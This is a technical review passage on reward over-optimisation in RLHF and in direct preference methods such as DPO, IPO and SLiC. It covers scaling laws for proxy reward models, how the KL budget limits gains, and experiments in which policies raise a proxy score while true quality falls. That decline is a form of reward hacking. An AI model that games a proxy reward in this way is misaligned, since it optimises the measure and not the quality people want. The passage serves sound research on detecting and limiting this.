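Bounds and penalties limit how far a policy moves, but theory rarely predicts the point where moving further makes its responses worse. To find that point, researchers need a measure of quality that training does not maximise. Some use a "gold" reward model, a strong model whose scores they treat as the truth, and others use an outside judge such as GPT-4. They plot this quality against the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. When over-optimisation occurs, quality rises with divergence, peaks and then falls.

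### Curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first extensive measurements. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies using either PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n.

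If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

- d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and
- d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are fitted constants. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which makes the peak later and higher. The best-of-n formula also passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

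In these experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so its effect on quality was the same as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, because a policy can change in many ways unrelated to the reward. Methods this different can therefore reach the same divergence with different amounts of optimisation.

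The proxy score itself often grows roughly in proportion to √KL. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that at the RLHF optimum the gain in reward is exactly

β·[KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)],

and presents this as disproving the √KL rule. The formula is correct, since it follows from averaging log(π*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z under each policy and subtracting. But it is compatible with the rule. If the reference policy's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, both divergences equal s²/(2β²), so the gain is s²/β, which is s·√(2KL). The rule does fail for other distributions, and it must fail eventually for any bounded reward, whose gain cannot exceed its range.

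### How the KL budget depends on the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data delayed over-optimisation, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. Two limits apply to a policy that has learned from M comparisons and is within K nats of the reference policy.

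1. The divergence limits the gain to s·√(2K), whatever the policy knows.
2. The comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. On average, the policy can't do better than always giving the best relevant response among those 2M, which limits the gain to s·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

The smaller limit applies, so the useful KL budget grows with log(pM). With p = 1, a dataset of 92,000 pairs would give a budget of about 12 nats, and doubling the data would add only 0.7 nats.

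To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) fitted these peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The growth is clearly logarithmic rather than a power of M, but the fits for √(log M) and log M are too close to tell which is right for this proxy. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better when the labels had no noise.

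The theory explains a plateau but not the fall after the peak. Its ideal proxy gives each response the average true reward implied by the data, so optimising that proxy further never lowers expected quality. A trained reward model, however, can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar responses. The theory also assumes a normal distribution, which excludes the heavy-tailed errors discussed in the previous section. The experiments only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model. Some of the divergence of a policy trained with PPO or DPO comes from irrelevant changes, so 12 nats does not indicate when to stop such a run.

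### DPO, IPO and SLiC at three model sizes

Direct preference methods also over-optimise, even though they have no separate proxy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They made one pass over about 92,000 preference pairs from TL;DR, using seven values of β for each of DPO, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

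All three methods produced humps, with the lowest values of β leading to high divergence and lower win rates. They differed as follows.

| Method | Target for h | KL reached at the same β | Over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Infinite | Higher | Clear |
| SLiC | 1/β, with no pull back from above | Similar to DPO | Clear |
| IPO | 1/β, with a pull back from above | Generally lower | Clear in smaller models, little or none at 6.9 billion |

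The IPO loss in this experiment was (βh − 1)², so its target for h was 1/β, twice the 1/(2β) of the original version. Despite this looser target, IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did at the same β. Of the model sizes tested, the 1-billion-parameter models drifted furthest and began to get worse almost immediately under every loss.

In most runs with a weak penalty at 6.9 billion parameters, quality peaked within the first quarter of the data, then declined as the divergence kept rising. A quarter of the data is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates at a batch size of 128, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 updates. Rafailov and colleagues evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so they couldn't locate the peak precisely.

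With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about six points. The hump is convincing because it recurs across many runs, but the finding that IPO hardly over-optimised at the largest size rests on only seven values of β. Only β was tuned, and all three methods used the learning rate and other settings from the original DPO code.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The fit therefore confirms that win rates rise and then fall as KL increases, but it does not show that direct methods follow the same law as reinforcement learning.

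The usual training statistics did not predict the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the preference loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. As the log-probability of preferred responses fell, win rates first rose and then dropped, which supports the earlier point that likelihood displacement is not always harmful.

### Why a finite target did not prevent over-optimisation

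IPO's target limits the margin on the training pairs, but the policy can still change elsewhere. Expanding the loss that Rafailov and colleagues used shows how the restraint works:

(βh − 1)² = 1 − 2βh + β²h².

The second term rewards a larger margin and the third penalises it. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the known result that, if both responses in each pair come from the current policy, the average gradient of h² is proportional to the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref), so the third term acts as a true KL penalty. With fixed pairs, this holds only while the policy still gives responses like those in the data. Once the policy has moved away from the data, the penalty no longer covers the responses it produces. Near h = 0, DPO's loss contains approximately the same squared term, so it has the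 same weakness, and its restraint on the margin also weakens as h grows.

Rafailov and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step. They first trained it on three sequences with supervised learning, then on a single preference between two of those sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the training data, at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The amounts varied between runs, as expected if many policies have the same loss.

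This mechanism probably contributed to the decline in the summarisation runs, but that experiment can't separate its effect from those of other causes. Wrong labels can also lower quality, even under IPO, which still fits them, though only to a finite margin. Reliance on simple features, such as response length, can lower quality too. Length explained more of the implicit reward in the smaller models, though DPO with a length correction still over-optimised at 2.8 billion parameters. Length also explained more of the implicit reward at smaller KL budgets, so reliance on length alone is unlikely to explain why quality fell at larger budgets.

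The experiment also doesn't show which feature of IPO helped. SLiC has a finite target too but behaved like DPO, so the target alone can't explain IPO's advantage. The pull back towards the target or the squared loss might explain it. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes IPO as a classifier trained on soft labels, which express less than full certainty. It argues that these labels alone keep IPO's KL penalty from vanishing, and that label smoothing does the same for DPO. Comparing plain DPO with IPO changes both the labels and the shape of the loss, so it can't separate their effects.

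Nguyen and colleagues repeated the summarisation test with Llama 3.2 3B, using three random seeds and two passes over the data. They used the same gold reward model to label the pairs and judge the results. At β = 0.01, DPO's score peaked after 30–40% of the data and then fell, as did the scores of versions with a length penalty or an added supervised loss. χPO, which has a stronger penalty, did not over-optimise. Their own method, IS-DPO, also avoided the decline, and its divergence levelled off at about 30 nats.

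IS-DPO multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by

w = [π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)]·[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)],

up to a maximum. (The printed formula takes the larger of w and the limit, but a cap requires the smaller.) Without the cap, this weighting would make fixed pairs from the reference policy stand in for new samples from the current one. In practice the weights mostly shrank during training. If both responses have become e^5 times less likely, w is e^(−10), or 0.00005, and the pair almost stops affecting the policy. Nguyen and colleagues accordingly compare the effect to early stopping. The implicit reward remains unbounded, but pairs whose responses have lost probability can no longer push the policy much further.

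### Comparisons of objectives and sampling methods

In 2025, Sun and colleagues ran a more carefully tuned comparison that helps separate the effect of a finite target from that of a squared loss. They started from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and generated responses to 120,000 prompts from real chatbot users. They used a 340-billion-parameter reward model both to label the response pairs and to judge the trained policies. They chose each method's settings, and the checkpoint to evaluate, by the reward model's scores on 1,024 validation prompts.

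Besides DPO, the experiments used two losses that fit βh to a constant multiple of the judge's reward gap for each pair. One is DPO's logistic loss with soft labels, and the other is a squared loss. The table gives win rates against the supervised model on 1,024 test prompts. The smaller model's results have 95% intervals over three runs, and the larger model's results come from a single run.

| Training | Target for βh | 8 billion | 70 billion |
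|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | Infinite | 70.5% ± 1.2 | 81.7% |
| Logistic loss, offline | Judge's reward gap | 69.1% ± 1.5 | 78.7% |
| Squared loss, offline | Judge's reward gap | 63.3% ± 1.3 | 72.1% |
| Logistic loss, online, scored by the judge | Judge's reward gap | 78.6% ± 0.1 | 85.7% |
| Logistic loss, online, scored by a learned reward model | Learned reward gap | 57.3% ± 1.6 | 52.9% |

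At 8 billion parameters, replacing DPO's infinite target with a finite one made no clear difference, while replacing the logistic loss with a squared one lowered the score by about six points. This suggests that IPO's lower scores on some benchmarks may come from its squared loss rather than its finite target. The evidence is indirect, because IPO gives every pair the same target and the tested methods don't. The test is also a poor measure of over-optimisation, because choosing each checkpoint by the judge's scores removes most of the harm from training too long.

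Online training was the best method when the judge scored new responses, because the scores stayed accurate throughout training. It was the worst when a reward model learned from the same preference data scored them. In that case, it barely improved on the supervised model, and the learned score kept rising while the judge's score fell. Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Tang, Guo and others (2024) in which online and offline methods both over-optimised, but offline methods declined more. The value of online sampling depends on the quality of the scores, so neither result implies that it is always safer.

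Public benchmarks give a less controlled comparison of DPO and IPO themselves. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists the following results for models trained on responses to UltraFeedback prompts.

| Model and benchmark | DPO | IPO | ε-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 26.8% | 20.3% | 35.6% |
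| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 16.3% | 16.2% | 17.2% |
| Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 40.3% | 35.6% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 30.5% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, MT-Bench | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.0 |

DPO scores higher than IPO on AlpacaEval 2 but lower on MT-Bench. The table has no margins of error, though with 805 questions the standard error of each AlpacaEval score should be about 1.5 points. Sun and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores fluctuated so much during training that they were hardly informative. Lee and colleagues copied the DPO and IPO results, along with DPO's best β of 0.01, from the paper that introduced SimPO. The table doesn't establish that IPO's β was chosen as carefully. Gorbatovski and colleagues report the same two figures for DPO and IPO with a fixed reference on Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the two papers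 are not independent evidence that DPO beats IPO.

### ε-DPO and the trade-off between KL and quality

ε-DPO is Lee and colleagues' own method, which adjusts β for each pair during training. It leaves the DPO loss and its unbounded reward in place.

1. At each step, it estimates the policies that training with a slightly lower β, β/(1 + ε), and a slightly higher one, β/(1 − ε), would have produced. It does this by moving the current policy's logits a little away from the reference policy's, or a little towards them.
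2. For each pair, it calculates log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) under the current policy and both estimates.
3. If this quantity rises steadily as β falls, the pair uses the lower β. If it rises steadily as β rises, the pair uses the higher one. Otherwise β stays the same.
4. The average over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

The calculation reuses logits that DPO already computes, so it requires no extra passes through the model. Each adjustment is small, but the changes accumulate. At ε = 0.01, if every pair resulted in the lower value for 100 steps, β would fall by a factor of 2.7. A large ε can therefore weaken the penalty quickly, and in the Llama 3 runs a larger ε made both the divergence and the win rate rise faster.

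To measure the trade-off between win rate and divergence, Lee and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on HH-RLHF conversations at β = 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. PairRM, a small model that ranks responses, compared the trained models' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO. It also had a higher win rate at a given divergence than Gorbatovski and colleagues' two versions of DPO with a moving reference policy, which drifted further than both ε-DPO and standard DPO. All methods used the same learning rate, and ε and the schedule for moving the reference policy were each tested at only one setting.

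ε-DPO's advantage over the moving reference is less clear on AlpacaEval 2. With Llama 3, its length-controlled win rate was 46.4%, against 43.5% for the better moving-reference version, but its uncorrected win rate was lower, at 44.9% against 46.8%. Lee and colleagues searched over four learning rates and three values of ε for ε-DPO on this benchmark, but took the other methods' results from earlier papers. The KL experiment is better evidence for adjusting β by pair, but it did not include IPO, so it can't show whether an adaptive penalty works better than a bounded reward.

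### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test of bounded against unbounded objectives would start every method from the same reference policy and the same labelled pairs. All methods would be offline, or all would be online with the same number of new labels from the same source. Otherwise, a method with access to the judge would have an advantage unrelated to its objective.

β should vary separately for each method, because the same value restrains IPO more than DPO, and papers disagree by a factor of two about IPO's target. Each method would get the same number of trials for β and the learning rate. Researchers would then compare quality at the same KL(π ‖ π_ref), measured on new responses from the trained policy. Gao and colleagues' warning about unequal use of KL is less serious here than for PPO and best-of-n, since DPO and IPO both apply gradient descent to the same pairs, but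 it still makes the full curve more informative than a single point.

The test should also use the same stopping rule for bounded and unbounded rewards. That rule can't be based on preference accuracy, which did not track win rates in Rafailov and colleagues' runs. One option is to choose the best checkpoint with one judge and evaluate it with another. The test should also report quality after a fixed, longer run. PAR and unshaped PPO were about equally good at their best checkpoints but differed greatly in quality at the end of training, so either measurement alone would have been misleading.

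Testing DPO with a label-smoothing rate of about 38% would help to explain any difference between DPO and IPO, because this variant has the same target margin as IPO but keeps the logistic loss. Comparing it with plain DPO would isolate the effect of the finite target, and comparing it with IPO would isolate the effect of the squared loss.

Such a test would also need many more prompts than the 256 in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment. Each method needs about 2,100 independent prompts for a three-percentage-point difference between two win rates near 50% to fall just outside the 95% margin of error. The test would need repeated training runs too, because adding prompts doesn't reduce the variation between random seeds.
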